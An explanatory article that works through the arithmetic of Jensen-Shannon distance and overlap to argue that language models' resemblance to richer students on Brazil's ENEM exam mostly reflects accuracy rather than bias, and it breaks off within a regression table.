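# Does a language model's similarity to a social group on a multiple-choice test show bias, or only accuracy?

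## What does it mean for a model to answer a test like one group of people?

Researchers often give language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same multiple-choice tests that people take. Usually they want a score, but some compare the option a model picks on each question with the answers of different social groups, such as rich and poor, old and young, or Americans and Ethiopians. If the model's answers are closer to one group's than to another's, people often conclude that the model is biased towards the closer group.

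On a test with right answers, a model may answer like one group because of bias, or only because both are often correct. Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures*, gave three language models the national exam that Brazilian students take to enter university, and compared the models' answers with those of students at eight levels of family wealth and education. In most subjects the models' answers were closer to those of rich students than to those of poor ones. The models may have picked up something particular to well-off people, whose writing may be over-represented in the training text. But the models were also usually right in those subjects, and rich students are right more often than poor ones (77% of the time at the top level, 47% at the bottom), so the models would match rich students more often through correct answers alone. We can't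 tell from this pattern which explanation is true, because either would produce it.

### How a question becomes a set of shares

One humanities question from the 2022 exam describes two sisters, born in Lebanon to unmarried Syrian parents, whom neither country will register. It asks for the name of their condition, and the options are exiled, stateless (the correct answer), fugitives, refugees and clandestine. An answer distribution gives the share of a group's answers, or of a model's probability, that falls on each option, whereas a score records only whether the answer was correct.

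For a group of students the distribution is a matter of counting. If $n_q$ students answered question $q$, and $n_{a,q}$ of them chose option $a$, the group's share for that option is

$$P_H(a|q) = \frac{n_{a,q}}{n_q}$$

Locatelli and colleagues computed this for all students together and separately for each socioeconomic level. Besides the five options, they included a sixth category for answers that matched none of them.

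A model is a single respondent, so its shares come from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and before each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When the text so far is an exam question and an instruction to reply with one letter, the probabilities of "A", "B", "C", "D" and "E" serve as its answer distribution. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Locatelli and colleagues used OpenAI's interface, which returned the five most likely tokens with the logarithms of their probabilities. When one of the five was not an answer letter, they dropped it and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one. For example, if a model gives "B" a probability of 0.76, "D" 0.19 and tokens that aren't answer letters the remaining 0.05, rescaling gives "B" 0.80 and "D" 0.20.

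If a company doesn't expose these probabilities, researchers can ask the model the same question many times and count its answers. Locatelli and colleagues did this with MariTalk, a Brazilian model trained on Portuguese text, drawing 100 answers per question. The resulting distribution is similar to one read from probabilities, but not identical, partly because of sampling error. If the true share of an answer is 0.80, an estimate from 100 draws will typically be off by about four percentage points. The provider's default settings can also make the answers more or less random.

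When half of a group picks "stateless" and half picks "refugees", the members disagree with each other, though they may each be quite sure. The same split in a model's probabilities reflects uncertainty within a single system. The two distributions can be compared numerically, but a close match doesn't mean the model resembles any member of the group.

Much of the later argument depends on question difficulty, which test designers measure by the share of test-takers who choose the correct option. The smaller the share, the harder the question. Blind guessing among five options gives 20%. The poorest level of students averaged 24% in natural sciences, hardly better than guessing, and 68% in languages. The wrong options affect difficulty as much as the subject does. Replacing the wrong option "refugees" with "astronauts" makes the question about the sisters easier, though it still requires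 the same knowledge. A strong wrong option can even pull the correct share below 20%.

Questions that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for a model. The three models did worse in mathematics and natural sciences, much as students did, but Locatelli and colleagues doubted that the cause was the same. They suspected that the models struggled with the structure of the questions, because both subjects require reasoning in several steps, which models of that period did poorly.

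### Two measures of closeness

With a distribution for the model and another for the group, the remaining job is to say how far apart they are. Locatelli and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance. It compares each distribution with the average of the two. Call the model's distribution $P$, the group's $Q$, and their average $M$, so that $M(a) = \frac{1}{2}(P(a) + Q(a))$ for every option $a$. Then

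$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}}$$

where an option with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. Each sum measures how badly the average would serve as a description of one of the two distributions. With logarithms to base 2, the distance runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no option in common.

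For example, the model above puts 0.80 on "stateless" and 0.20 on "refugees", and an invented group splits evenly between those options. The averages of the two are 0.65 for "stateless" and 0.35 for "refugees". The first sum is about 0.078 and the second is about 0.068. Adding half of each gives 0.073, and the square root of that is 0.27.

If the model instead puts all its probability on "stateless", its most probable answer stays the same, but its distance from the group doubles to 0.56. The measure therefore depends on how confident the model is as well as which answer it ranks first, so a model that is nearly certain of its answer will look unlike any group whose members disagree.

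Locatelli and colleagues chose this measure because it is symmetric (the distance from model to students equals the distance from students to model) and always finite. Some other common measures become infinite when students choose an option to which the model gives zero probability. They averaged the distance over all the questions in an exam to compare a model with a group. They label the result "Similarity" in their formula, which can mislead because a low value means that the answers are alike.

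An average over a group hides the individuals in it, and for some purposes the individuals are what a researcher needs. Overlap works with one test-taker at a time. For each question, look up the probability that the model gave to the option this person chose, then average over the $N$ questions:

$$O(h,m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} P_m(A_q = a_{q,h})$$

Here $a_{q,h}$ is the answer that person $h$ gave to question $q$, and $P_m$ is the probability the model assigned to that answer. Suppose a student answers three questions, and the model assigned probabilities of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.05 to the options the student chose. The overlap is 1.50 divided by 3, or 0.50. This means that if the model drew its answers at random from its own distribution, it would match the student on half the questions on average.

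Higher overlap means greater similarity, the reverse of the distance measure. The model's probabilities also limit how high its overlap can be. For example, a model that assigns 0.80 to its most probable option on every question can't have an overlap above 0.80 with anyone, even a student who chose that option every time. The advantage of overlap is that it gives one number per person, which a researcher can compare with that person's exam score and family background.

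Neither formula uses the answer key. A student and a model can agree because both know the sisters are stateless or because both mistakenly choose "refugees", and the formulas count both kinds of match by the same rule. Similarity measured without adjusting for how often each side is right can be called raw similarity.

### Resemblance as a definition of bias

Locatelli and colleagues link this arithmetic to bias only through an explicit definition: a model is biased towards a group if its answers resemble that group's more closely than those of other groups. They credit the definition to Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), who objected in *Which Humans?* to the habit of calling models "human-like" without saying which humans.

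Atari and colleagues gave an OpenAI model questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll about topics such as religion, trust and politics. They sampled 1,000 responses to each question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and far from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Among the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the model tended to resemble a nation less as that distance grew (a correlation of −0.70). They called this a "WEIRD bias", after the acronym for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies, and thought the most likely cause was where the training text came from.

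The model showed the same lean on a task that asks which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. Hair can be paired with beard because they share a category, or with shampoo because they are used together, and neither answer is a mistake. People in WEIRD societies favour pairs that share a category, and so did the model.

The same year, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, made a similar comparison within one country. They took 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls, read nine models' probabilities for the option letters, and compared the results with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Poll options are often ordered, from "a great deal" to "not at all", so they used the Wasserstein distance, which is larger when probability has to move further along the scale to make the two sets of answers match.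 Exam options have no such order, so "fugitives" is no nearer to "stateless" than "clandestine" is. On their scale, where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with people who call themselves very conservative.

Santurkar and colleagues offered their measure as a probe for understanding models and warned against treating it as a target, since matching a group with racist views more closely, for example, would not improve a model. They also noted that their questions, unlike those of a factual test, have no "correct" answer. A model's similarity to liberals in an opinion poll therefore can't straightforwardly be explained by saying that both got the question right. Applying the method to an exam makes that explanation possible. Researchers have continued to use the method to study values. In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?* (2025), Zhou, Constantinides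 and Quercia measured how closely five models' survey answers matched those of WEIRD countries.

Resembling a social group on a test is different from treating users unequally, and evidence about one doesn't settle whether the other is present. Someone who hears that a chatbot is biased towards the rich will probably picture unequal treatment, where a poor student asks for help and gets a worse answer than a rich student does. Testing for that means changing what the model knows about the user while the question stays the same. A resemblance study has no user in it. Locatelli and colleagues' exam prompts held an instruction and the question, with nothing about who was asking. A model could resemble rich students very closely and still give every student identical help, or it could resemble no group in particular and give condescending answers to anyone who mentions a poor neighbourhood.

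### Brazil's national exam and its data

The Exame Nacional do Ensino Médio, or ENEM, covers what Brazilian students learn up to the end of high school. It has an essay and 180 multiple-choice questions with five options each, 45 in each of four subjects (languages, humanities, natural sciences and mathematics). Five of the language questions come in an English and a Spanish version, and candidates choose between them. The November 2026 exam had 5,051,345 confirmed registrations, according to NovoEste's *Enem* (2026).

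Inep, the federal agency that runs the exam, prints the same questions in several orders to make cheating harder. Each question has its own identifier in the data, so researchers can still combine the answers to it from all versions. Locatelli and colleagues gave the models the 2022 version for people with impaired vision, which includes a written description with every image.

Candidates also fill in a questionnaire about their families, education and work. It had 25 questions in 2019, according to *Leia Me Enem 2019*, Inep's guide to that year's data. Locatelli and colleagues used thirteen of the items to build an index of socioeconomic status, following Inep's method. The items are the education of each parent and the number of bedrooms, bathrooms, cars, computers, refrigerators and similar goods in the home. The index has eight levels. Most parents at the lowest level got no further than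 middle school, while most at the highest have college degrees.

Inep publishes all of this except the essays, for which it releases only the grades. The data is valuable because it combines the text of the questions with each person's background and the option they chose on each question. The comparison needs all three, and a total score can't replace the individual answers. Exam boards that want to reuse questions have a reason to keep them secret, and detailed records of individuals are a privacy risk even without names.

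In Brazil, Inep replaces each candidate's registration number with a mask, but it found that outsiders could still identify some students by cross-checking the records against other sources. From the 2020 exam on, it dropped the variable that names a candidate's school. In March 2025 the Comissão Mista de Reavaliação de Informações, a federal committee that hears appeals over access to public information, turned down a citizen's request to make the fuller 2009–2019 records available again (*Decisão CMRI nº 52/2025/CMRI/CC/PR*, 2025).

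The format has since changed again. According to notes by thaismdr (2026), in *[Data] br_inep_enem*, a contributor to the open-data project Base dos Dados, the 2024 data have separate tables for participants and results instead of a single file. Researchers can relate overlap to family background only if a student's answers and questionnaire are in one record, or in records they can join. The 2022 data that Locatelli and colleagues used met that condition, but anyone repeating the study on a newer exam would have to check it first.

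## Why does an accurate model look closer to higher-scoring groups?

A model that assigns 100% probability to the correct answer on every exam question can't favour rich or poor students, because its output depends only on the answer key. Its Jensen-Shannon distance to rich students will still be smaller than its distance to poor students if rich students are right more often, and a few lines of algebra show why.

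### A model that is always right

On each question, this model gives the correct option a share of 1 and every other option 0. Let $p$ be the share of a group that answers correctly, and $h_w$ the share that picks wrong option $w$. The distance formula uses the average of the model's and the group's distributions, which is $(1+p)/2$ for the correct option and $h_w/2$ for each wrong one.

The model's sum has one term, since the model gives the wrong options nothing:

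$$\log_2\frac{1}{(1+p)/2} = 1-\log_2(1+p)$$

The group's sum has a term for the correct option and one for each wrong option:

$$p\log_2\frac{p}{(1+p)/2}+\sum_w h_w\log_2\frac{h_w}{h_w/2}$$

For every wrong option, the average is half the group's share. The fraction inside the logarithm is therefore 2, its base-2 logarithm is 1, and the option contributes the group's share, $h_w$. Together the wrong options contribute $1-p$, whether the group's mistakes are all on one option or spread over all four.

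Adding half of each sum gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the quantity under the square root in the distance formula:

$$D(p)=1+\frac{p}{2}\log_2 p-\frac{1+p}{2}\log_2(1+p)$$

Nothing is left in it except $p$. Its slope is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{p}{1+p}$, which is negative for every $p$, so the model gets closer to a group with every extra person who answers correctly. Taking the square root gives the distance:

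| Share of the group that is right | Distance from a perfect, certain model |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0 |

Suppose half the people in each of two groups correctly answer the question about the two stateless sisters. In one group, everyone else picks "refugees", while in the other, the rest divide evenly among the four wrong options. The model's distance from both groups is 0.56, even though they misunderstand the question in different ways.

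In the Brazilian scores for natural sciences, the poorest students averaged 24% and the richest 60%. If each group answered every question correctly at its average rate, a perfect model's distance would be 0.75 from the poorest students and 0.49 from the richest. In languages, where the averages were 68% and 90%, the distances would be 0.43 and 0.23. If bias means closer resemblance, this model is biased towards the rich in both subjects, although it has only answered correctly.

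Distance doesn't fall in a straight line as $p$ rises, so the mix of easy and hard questions on a real exam slightly affects the averages. If half of a group's members answer each question correctly, the group's average distance from a perfect model is 0.56. If all the members get the same half of the exam right and the other half wrong, the average is 0.50, although the overall score is the same. The average distance therefore depends on how a group's correct answers are spread across the questions as well as on how many there are, but not on which wrong options people chose.

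In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem when comparing language models with one another. They wanted a measure that wouldn't rate two models as more alike just because high accuracy left them less room to disagree, and they found that existing Jensen-Shannon measures fail this requirement.

### When the model is wrong

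The derivation requires the model to put all its probability on one option, but it doesn't require that option to be correct. If the model is certain of a wrong option, the same formula holds, with $p$ replaced by the share of the group that chose that option.

Suppose that on a hard question, 50% of a richer group chooses the correct answer and 20% chooses a tempting wrong one, while 30% of a poorer group chooses the correct answer and 40% chooses the tempting one. A model that is certain of the correct answer is at a distance of 0.56 from the richer group and 0.70 from the poorer group. A model that is certain of the tempting answer is at a distance of 0.78 from the richer group and 0.63 from the poorer group. Someone who looked only at the distances would conclude that this second model favours the poorer group.

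This reversal is usual but not guaranteed. A lower-scoring group gives more wrong answers, so the share of its members who choose a given wrong option is larger on average. But the higher-scoring group chooses some wrong options more often, because those options mostly attract people who know half the material. A model that chooses one of them will look closer to the higher-scoring group.

Over a whole exam, a model's right answers bring it closer to the higher-scoring group, and this effect is larger than the pull of its wrong answers toward the lower-scoring group. Suppose 80% of one group and 50% of another answer each question correctly, and both groups spread their mistakes evenly over four wrong options. If a model is certain of its answers, each question it gets right puts it 0.23 closer to the better group than to the weaker one, while each question it misses puts it only 0.08 closer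 to the weaker group. The better group therefore looks closer overall once the model is right more than about 25% of the time, which is little better than guessing among five options.

The three models that Locatelli and colleagues tested answered 58% to 95% of questions correctly in languages, humanities and natural sciences. In mathematics they answered 23% to 29% correctly, near the balance point in the invented example, and mathematics was the only subject in which the models' distance from students didn't shrink as socioeconomic status rose. Locatelli and colleagues also attribute this exception to the models' poor performance, which was more like that of poorer students. The invented groups are much tidier than real ones, so the numbers are close partly by luck, but the direction matches what the arithmetic predicts.

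### The same effect in overlap

A perfect, certain model gives a student's answer a probability of 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Its overlap with the student is the average of these probabilities over the exam, which equals the student's score, the share of questions they got right. Anything correlated with higher scores, such as wealth, parents' education or attending a private school, is therefore correlated with higher overlap to exactly the same degree.

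Most models are neither perfect nor certain. A simple version of an imperfect one puts probability $P$ on the correct option of every question and spreads the rest evenly over the other $k-1$ options. A student with accuracy $a$ picks the correct option a fraction $a$ of the time, where the model has $P$, and a wrong one the rest of the time, where it has $(1-P)/(k-1)$. Hence

$$O = aP+(1-a)\frac{1-P}{k-1}$$

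With $P=0.7$ and five options, each wrong option gets 0.3 divided by 4, or 0.075, and the formula simplifies to $O = 0.075+0.625a$. If two groups differ only in accuracy, with one right 77% of the time and the other 47% (the averages for the richest and poorest levels in Brazil), the overlap is 0.56 with the higher-scoring group and 0.37 with the lower-scoring one. The wrong options each group prefers don't affect the overlap, because the model gives every wrong option the same probability.

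The formula is linear in $a$, with slope $(kP-1)/(k-1)$. The slope is positive whenever $P$ is above $1/k$, the accuracy of blind guessing. Such a model resembles good students more than weak ones, and the slope gets steeper as the model gets more accurate. With five options, a model that gives each one a probability of 0.2 has an overlap of 0.2 with every student. In Locatelli and colleagues' data, students' overlap with GPT-3.5 similarly rose almost in a straight line with their accuracy.

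### Three sources of agreement

The simple model leaves out that real language models get some questions wrong more often than others and, when they err, choose some wrong options more often than others. Either pattern could make a language model's answers resemble those of one group in particular, so it helps to separate both patterns from overall accuracy.

Let $m_q$ be the probability the model gives to the correct option of question $q$, and $p_q$ the share of a group that gets it right. Draw one answer from the model and one from the group. They agree if both are correct, which happens with probability $m_q p_q$, or if both land on the same wrong option. Average this over all $N$ questions, and use the fact that the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The result is

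$$\text{agreement}=\bar m\,\bar p+\mathrm{Cov}(m_q,p_q)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\sum_{w}P_m(w|q)\,P_H(w|q)$$

where $\bar m$ and $\bar p$ are the two average accuracies, with the model's measured by probability, and the inner sum runs over wrong options. If everyone in the group answers every question, this agreement is also the group's average overlap with the model.

The product of the accuracies, $\bar m\bar p$, is the same for any two groups with the same score. Goel and colleagues point out that, even with no shared background, two unrelated answerers will agree on at least 81% of questions if each is right 90% of the time, and on at least 25% if each is right half the time.

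The covariance measures difficulty alignment. It is positive when the model does best on the questions people find easy, and negative when it does best on the ones they find hard. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 on one half of an exam and 0.5 on the other half. One group is 80% right on the first half and 40% on the second, and another group has the reverse pattern. The chance that model and group are both right is 0.46 for the group that shares the model's strengths and 0.38 for the other. Accuracy can't explain that difference, because both groups score 60%. Similarly, if well-off students found certain topics easier than equally good students from poor families did, and the model was also better at those topics, the covariance would be higher for the well-off students.

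In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), Athreya and Malladi isolated the same quantity in a task with pictures. They compared 45 vision models with ten people who had identified objects from filled silhouettes. They counted how often a model and the people were both right or both wrong about an image, then subtracted the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce. The remainder is twice the covariance, which they rescaled to get what they call "a chance-corrected covariance that accuracy leaves free". In 37% of pairs of models, the more accurate model was less human-like by this measure.

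Two equally accurate groups can also differ in their agreement with a model if they choose different wrong options. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.80 to the correct answer, "stateless", and 0.20 to "refugees", while half of each group answers correctly. If the rest of the first group chooses "refugees" and the rest of the second chooses "exiled", their agreement with the model is 0.50 and 0.40, respectively. The gap comes entirely from the wrong answer that the model shares with the first group.

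Some agreement on wrong options happens by chance, though, and it happens more often with a group that errs more. Goel and colleagues estimate this chance agreement by assuming that the model and the group each spread their errors evenly over the $k-1$ wrong options, which gives $(1-\bar m)(1-\bar p)/(k-1)$. An even spread is a reasonable baseline on a multiple-choice test because the letters have no fixed meaning across questions. "B" may be "stateless" in one question and a chemical formula in another.

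Adding this to the product of the accuracies gives the whole accuracy effect, the part of raw similarity that follows only from how often each side is right. For the model with $P=0.7$ and the two groups above, it works out as follows:

| | Group right 77% of the time | Group right 47% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Same wrong option by chance | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy effect | 0.56 | 0.37 |

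These overlaps come from the simple formula, which uses only accuracy. Overlaps in real data would also include the covariance and any excess agreement on wrong options, and we could learn something about a group only from those two terms.

Even covariance and wrong-answer agreement need careful interpretation. A question that is hard for everybody raises the model's covariance with every group, and a wrong option that many people in every group choose raises its agreement with every group, so a positive value for one group means little without another group's value for comparison. Accuracy also limits both measures. If a group is right on nearly everything, its results vary little from easy questions to hard ones, which leaves little for the model's results to covary with, and the group has few wrong answers for the model to share. Correcting for this limit takes more than subtraction, and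 there are several ways to do it.

### The effect of confidence

Accuracy can't be the whole reason, because GPT-3.5 was closer to the students than GPT-4 or MariTalk was in all four subjects, including subjects where it scored worse than both. Locatelli and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 was less confident in its answers, which brings a model closer to any group whose members disagree. On average, it gave its most probable option a probability of 0.75, compared with 0.83 for MariTalk and 0.90 for GPT-4.

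Suppose two models rank the correct option first on every question, so each would get full marks by answering with its top choice. One gives that option a probability of 0.75 and the other 0.90, and both spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. A group that is 50% right, with its errors also spread evenly, is at a distance of 0.22 from the less confident model and 0.38 from the more confident one. For a group that is 80% right, the distances are 0.05 and 0.12. The less confident model is closer to both groups, even though the two models give the same answers.

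Lowering the probability a model gives the correct option can reverse which group it looks closer to, even if its score doesn't change. If the model gives the correct option 0.40 and each of the others 0.15, it still ranks the correct option first every time and gets a perfect score. But its distance is now 0.09 from the group that is half right and 0.35 from the group that is 80% right, because 40% is much closer to 50% than to 80%.

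Unlike distance, overlap still places the model closer to the better group when the probabilities are the same 0.40 and 0.15, averaging 0.35 for that group and 0.28 for the weaker one. When the model gives the correct option the highest probability, extra confidence also raises its overlap with any group that does better than guessing. For the group that is half right, average overlap rises from 0.41 with the model at 0.75 to 0.46 with the model at 0.90, whereas by distance the model at 0.75 is closer. The measures differ because distance is smallest when the model reproduces a group's proportions, including its disagreement, while overlap is largest when the model puts all its probability on the group's most common answer. They may therefore give different answers about which model is most like a group, and a study that reports only one should say which kind of similarity it means.

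A researcher could avoid the problem by ignoring probabilities and comparing only top choices, but top choices can misrepresent how similar two models are. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models that split their probability between two options, one 0.49 to 0.51 and the other 0.51 to 0.49. Their top choices differ, although the models are almost identical. A model at 0.99 to 0.01 has the same top choice as one at 0.51 to 0.49, even though their probabilities are very different.

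Confidence also depends on settings that have nothing to do with knowledge. Temperature, for example, flattens or sharpens the probabilities from which a model draws its answers. Changing it keeps the options in the same order, so the top choices stay the same, but it changes the model's distance from every group. Some of MariTalk's apparent resemblance to people may therefore come from the temperature its provider chose.

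### How near models are to full marks

If a model were always right and certain, its similarity to a group would depend only on the group's score. Suppose a model draws the correct answer 95% of the time. On those draws, it matches a student exactly when the student is right. Agreement can differ from score only on the other 5% of draws, so the model's agreement with any group must be within five percentage points of that group's average score.

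When two groups score 77% and 47%, a model that draws the correct answer 95% of the time will agree more with the higher-scoring group, whatever mistakes they share. At the extreme, its agreement could fall to 72% with that group and rise to 52% with the other, which still leaves a 20-point gap. For a model that draws the correct answer 70% of the time, each figure could move by up to 30 points, enough in principle to close the gap. If a model is always right and always certain, its probability on the correct option never varies, so the covariance is zero. It also never agrees with a group on a wrong option, so its agreement with each group equals that group's score.

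The models in the Brazilian study weren't close to this in every subject. GPT-4 got 93% in humanities but 23% in mathematics, where it had to answer with a single token and so couldn't write out any working. Newer models do well in mathematics too. In *Alvorada-Bench*, Godoy (2025) tested twenty models in August 2025 on Brazilian entrance exam questions that didn't need a picture. On the 2024 ENEM, OpenAI's o3 got every language question right and at least 94% in each of the other areas. Godoy treats the scores as upper bounds because the questions were already public and some could have been in a model's training data.

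Scores are almost the same on exams held after training ended. For the *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), Laitz, Almeida and colleagues collected questions from 13 such Brazilian exams, including ENEM and tests for accountants, doctors and lawyers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 95.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 92.9%. Maritaca AI's *Sabiá 4 Thinking* reports 96.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 95.7% for GPT-5.4 and 95.4% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on questions from the entrance exams of two leading universities, USP and UNICAMP.

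AI models have also scored highly on exams in other countries. In January 2026, ChatGPT scored 97% across 15 subjects of Japan's unified university entrance exam, with full marks in nine of them (IntelliNews, *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams*, 2026). In November 2026, a Korea Times reporter gave that year's Korean entrance exam to three AI tools. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, answered all 74 of the English reading and mathematics questions correctly (Jung, *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, 2026). If it was also certain of each answer, its overlap with any Korean student on those questions would equal the student's own mark.

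A single run doesn't show how certain a model was. But when a model draws its answers at random according to its own probabilities, its score estimates the average probability it gives to correct options, and that average sets the limit. A new study that compared a leading model scoring around 95% with Brazilian students grouped by income, region or type of school would mostly reproduce the ranking of those groups by exam results.

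The remaining mistakes may also have little to do with what students find difficult. Free Perplexity got 71 of Jung's 74 questions right. It answered one incorrectly and left two blank because it couldn't reliably read a chart and a graph from the uploaded files. Free ChatGPT gave two wrong answers in mathematics and marked twelve more as unconfirmed. A blank caused by an unreadable file doesn't reflect any group's misconceptions, so it would add noise to any comparison of wrong answers.

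Researchers can get enough errors to study by using weaker models or harder exams. Godoy's twenty models averaged 86% on ENEM questions but only 61% on those from the Instituto Militar de Engenharia, a military engineering school. But the people who apply to such a school probably represent a much narrower range of Brazilian society than the millions who take ENEM. Using weaker models avoids that problem, but findings about them may not apply to the models most people now use.

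## What did the Brazilian exam study find?

In the Brazilian data, the models' answers matched those of richer students more often because richer students got more questions right. When Locatelli and colleagues compared students with the same score, family background made almost no difference to how often a student's answers matched a model's. But they could have missed a small tendency for the models to make the same mistakes as one group more than another, and their table of student scores probably doesn't show average scores.

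### Three models on 184 questions

The models answered four more questions than a candidate does. Taking both the English and the Spanish versions of the foreign-language questions added five, but Inep had annulled one mathematics question. Locatelli and colleagues used the November 2022 exam because it was the newest one with student records when they started. GPT-4's training data ran into January 2022, so it might have included older exams.

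The prompt had no worked examples. The questions stayed in Portuguese, but the two OpenAI models received the instruction in English, which improved their accuracy. The three models' scores were as follows (the last column combines the four subjects, weighted by number of questions):

| Model | Languages | Humanities | Natural sciences | Mathematics | Whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 87% | 58% | 29% | 63% |
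| GPT-4 | 84% | 93% | 71% | 23% | 68% |
| MariTalk | 82% | 95% | 72% | 29% | 70% |

MariTalk did about as well as GPT-4. In natural sciences, Locatelli and colleagues' scores put MariTalk level with GPT-4 and well ahead of GPT-3.5, although their introduction describes both GPT models as "far superior" in that subject.

In mathematics all three models did little better than guessing. The limit of one token per answer probably hurt them, just as having to answer at once would hurt most people doing multi-step arithmetic. Training also affects mathematics scores. In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto gave ten newer models the 2022 and 2023 exams. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 30% in mathematics, while o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, got 84%.

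In languages, humanities and natural sciences, the distance between models and students shrank as socioeconomic status (SES) rose, but neighbouring SES levels didn't differ significantly, especially in natural sciences. This is weak evidence that neighbouring levels are equally distant from the models, because each distance is an average over only 45 or 50 questions that vary a lot in difficulty, so the margins of error are wide. Since every level answered the same questions, comparing two levels question by question would remove much of that variation.

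The models looked closer to rich students in every subject except mathematics, and that exception probably holds only for these models and this prompt. A model that scores 84% in mathematics should look closer to rich students in that subject too.

### What the student scores probably measure

Locatelli and colleagues also published a table of student results for each socioeconomic level, with a caption that describes the figures as average percentages of correct answers. If they were averages over thousands of students, they could take any value. Instead, every one of them matches a whole number of questions, with the decimals after the second cut off. For example, 0.66 in humanities is 30 questions out of 45, or 0.667 without its last digit. Converting the whole table gives these counts:

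| SES level | Languages (of 50) | Humanities (of 45) | Natural sciences (of 45) | Mathematics (of 44) | Total (of 184) | Published overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (poorest) | 34 | 30 | 11 | 12 | 87 (47.3%) | 47% |
| II | 35 | 30 | 12 | 14 | 91 (49.5%) | 49% |
| III | 38 | 33 | 13 | 17 | 101 (54.9%) | 54% |
| IV | 40 | 33 | 13 | 18 | 104 (56.5%) | 56% |
| V | 40 | 33 | 15 | 19 | 107 (58.2%) | 58% |
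| VI | 43 | 37 | 19 | 25 | 124 (67.4%) | 67% |
| VII | 44 | 39 | 25 | 26 | 134 (72.8%) | 72% |
| VIII (richest) | 45 | 40 | 27 | 30 | 142 (77.2%) | 77% |

Only about half of all two-digit percentages correspond to a whole number of questions in subjects of this size, so it's very unlikely that all 32 subject figures would do so by chance. The totals fit as well. The figures also can't be the scores of a typical student at each level, because each candidate answers 45 language questions, not 50.

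Locatelli and colleagues most likely took each level's most common answer to every question and counted how many of those answers were right. This is an inference from the numbers, and counting the questions that more than half the group got right would also give whole numbers. But they scored the models on their top choice, and a group's most common answer is the natural counterpart to that.

A group's most common answer can be right even when most of its members are wrong. If 35% of a group picks the correct option and no more than 25% picks any one wrong option, the question counts as correct for the group, although 65% of its members missed it. The share of questions counted as correct for a group can therefore be much higher than its members' average score.

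Other data on the exam suggest that the table's eight figures aren't averages. The 665,421 candidates in Taschetto and Fileto's study averaged 39.8%, which is below all eight, yet the average for all candidates has to lie between the averages of the poorest and richest groups. Only a quarter of the candidates scored above 47.8%, so if the table did show averages, a typical student from the poorest level would be close to the top quarter. Taschetto and Fileto also used the 2023 exam and included only candidates with certain versions of the test booklet, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

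The mathematics results alone don't settle the question. *A Matemática no Enem 2023* (Moraes, Pontes and Soares, 2025) analysed the results of 2.2 million candidates in the following year's exam and found an average of about 15 correct answers out of 45, or 33%. Half the candidates got 13 or fewer. The published figures for mathematics run from 27% to 68%, so an average of 33% could be consistent with them if most candidates came from the lower levels.

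Inep's averages don't help here because they aren't percentages. The agency reports scores on a scale from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a student's ability from which questions the student got right, how hard each one is and how easily it can be guessed. *Enem 2023* (2024), its presentation of that year's results, gives an average of 534.9 in mathematics and 516.2 in languages. Mathematics had the highest average of the four multiple-choice subjects, even though candidates got only a third of the mathematics questions right.

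This possible misreading may also have affected another study. Godoy took the human baseline for the 2024 exam from Locatelli and colleagues, and reported that even the weakest of twenty models, GPT-4.1 Nano, scored below students only in mathematics. If the baseline came from this table, it was probably too high, and with a correct one GPT-4.1 Nano might not score below students in mathematics either.

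The mistake matters less for the question of bias than it might seem, because richer students still do better in every subject, and the accuracy effect depends on that difference. But 47% and 77% are poor estimates of how often the poorest and richest students answer correctly. The study's regressions imply lower rates.

### Family background with accuracy held fixed

Locatelli and colleagues then looked at individual students instead of groups to separate background from accuracy. They used linear regressions to predict each student's overlap with a language model. A linear regression finds the weighted sum of predictors that comes closest to an outcome. Each predictor's weight, called its coefficient, is the change in the outcome associated with a one-unit increase in that predictor when the others stay the same. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictors account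 for, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Predictors | Constant | Accuracy coefficient | SES coefficient | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | SES | 0.1642 | – | 0.0321 | 0.174 |
| GPT-3.5 | Accuracy | 0.1003 | 0.6277 | – | 0.889 |
| GPT-3.5 | Both | 0.1024 | 0.6300 | −0.0006 | 0.889 |
| GPT-4 | Both | 0.0779 | 0.7539 | −0.0008 | 0.904 |
| MariTalk | Both | 0.0098 | 0.6535 | −0.0006 | 0.893 |

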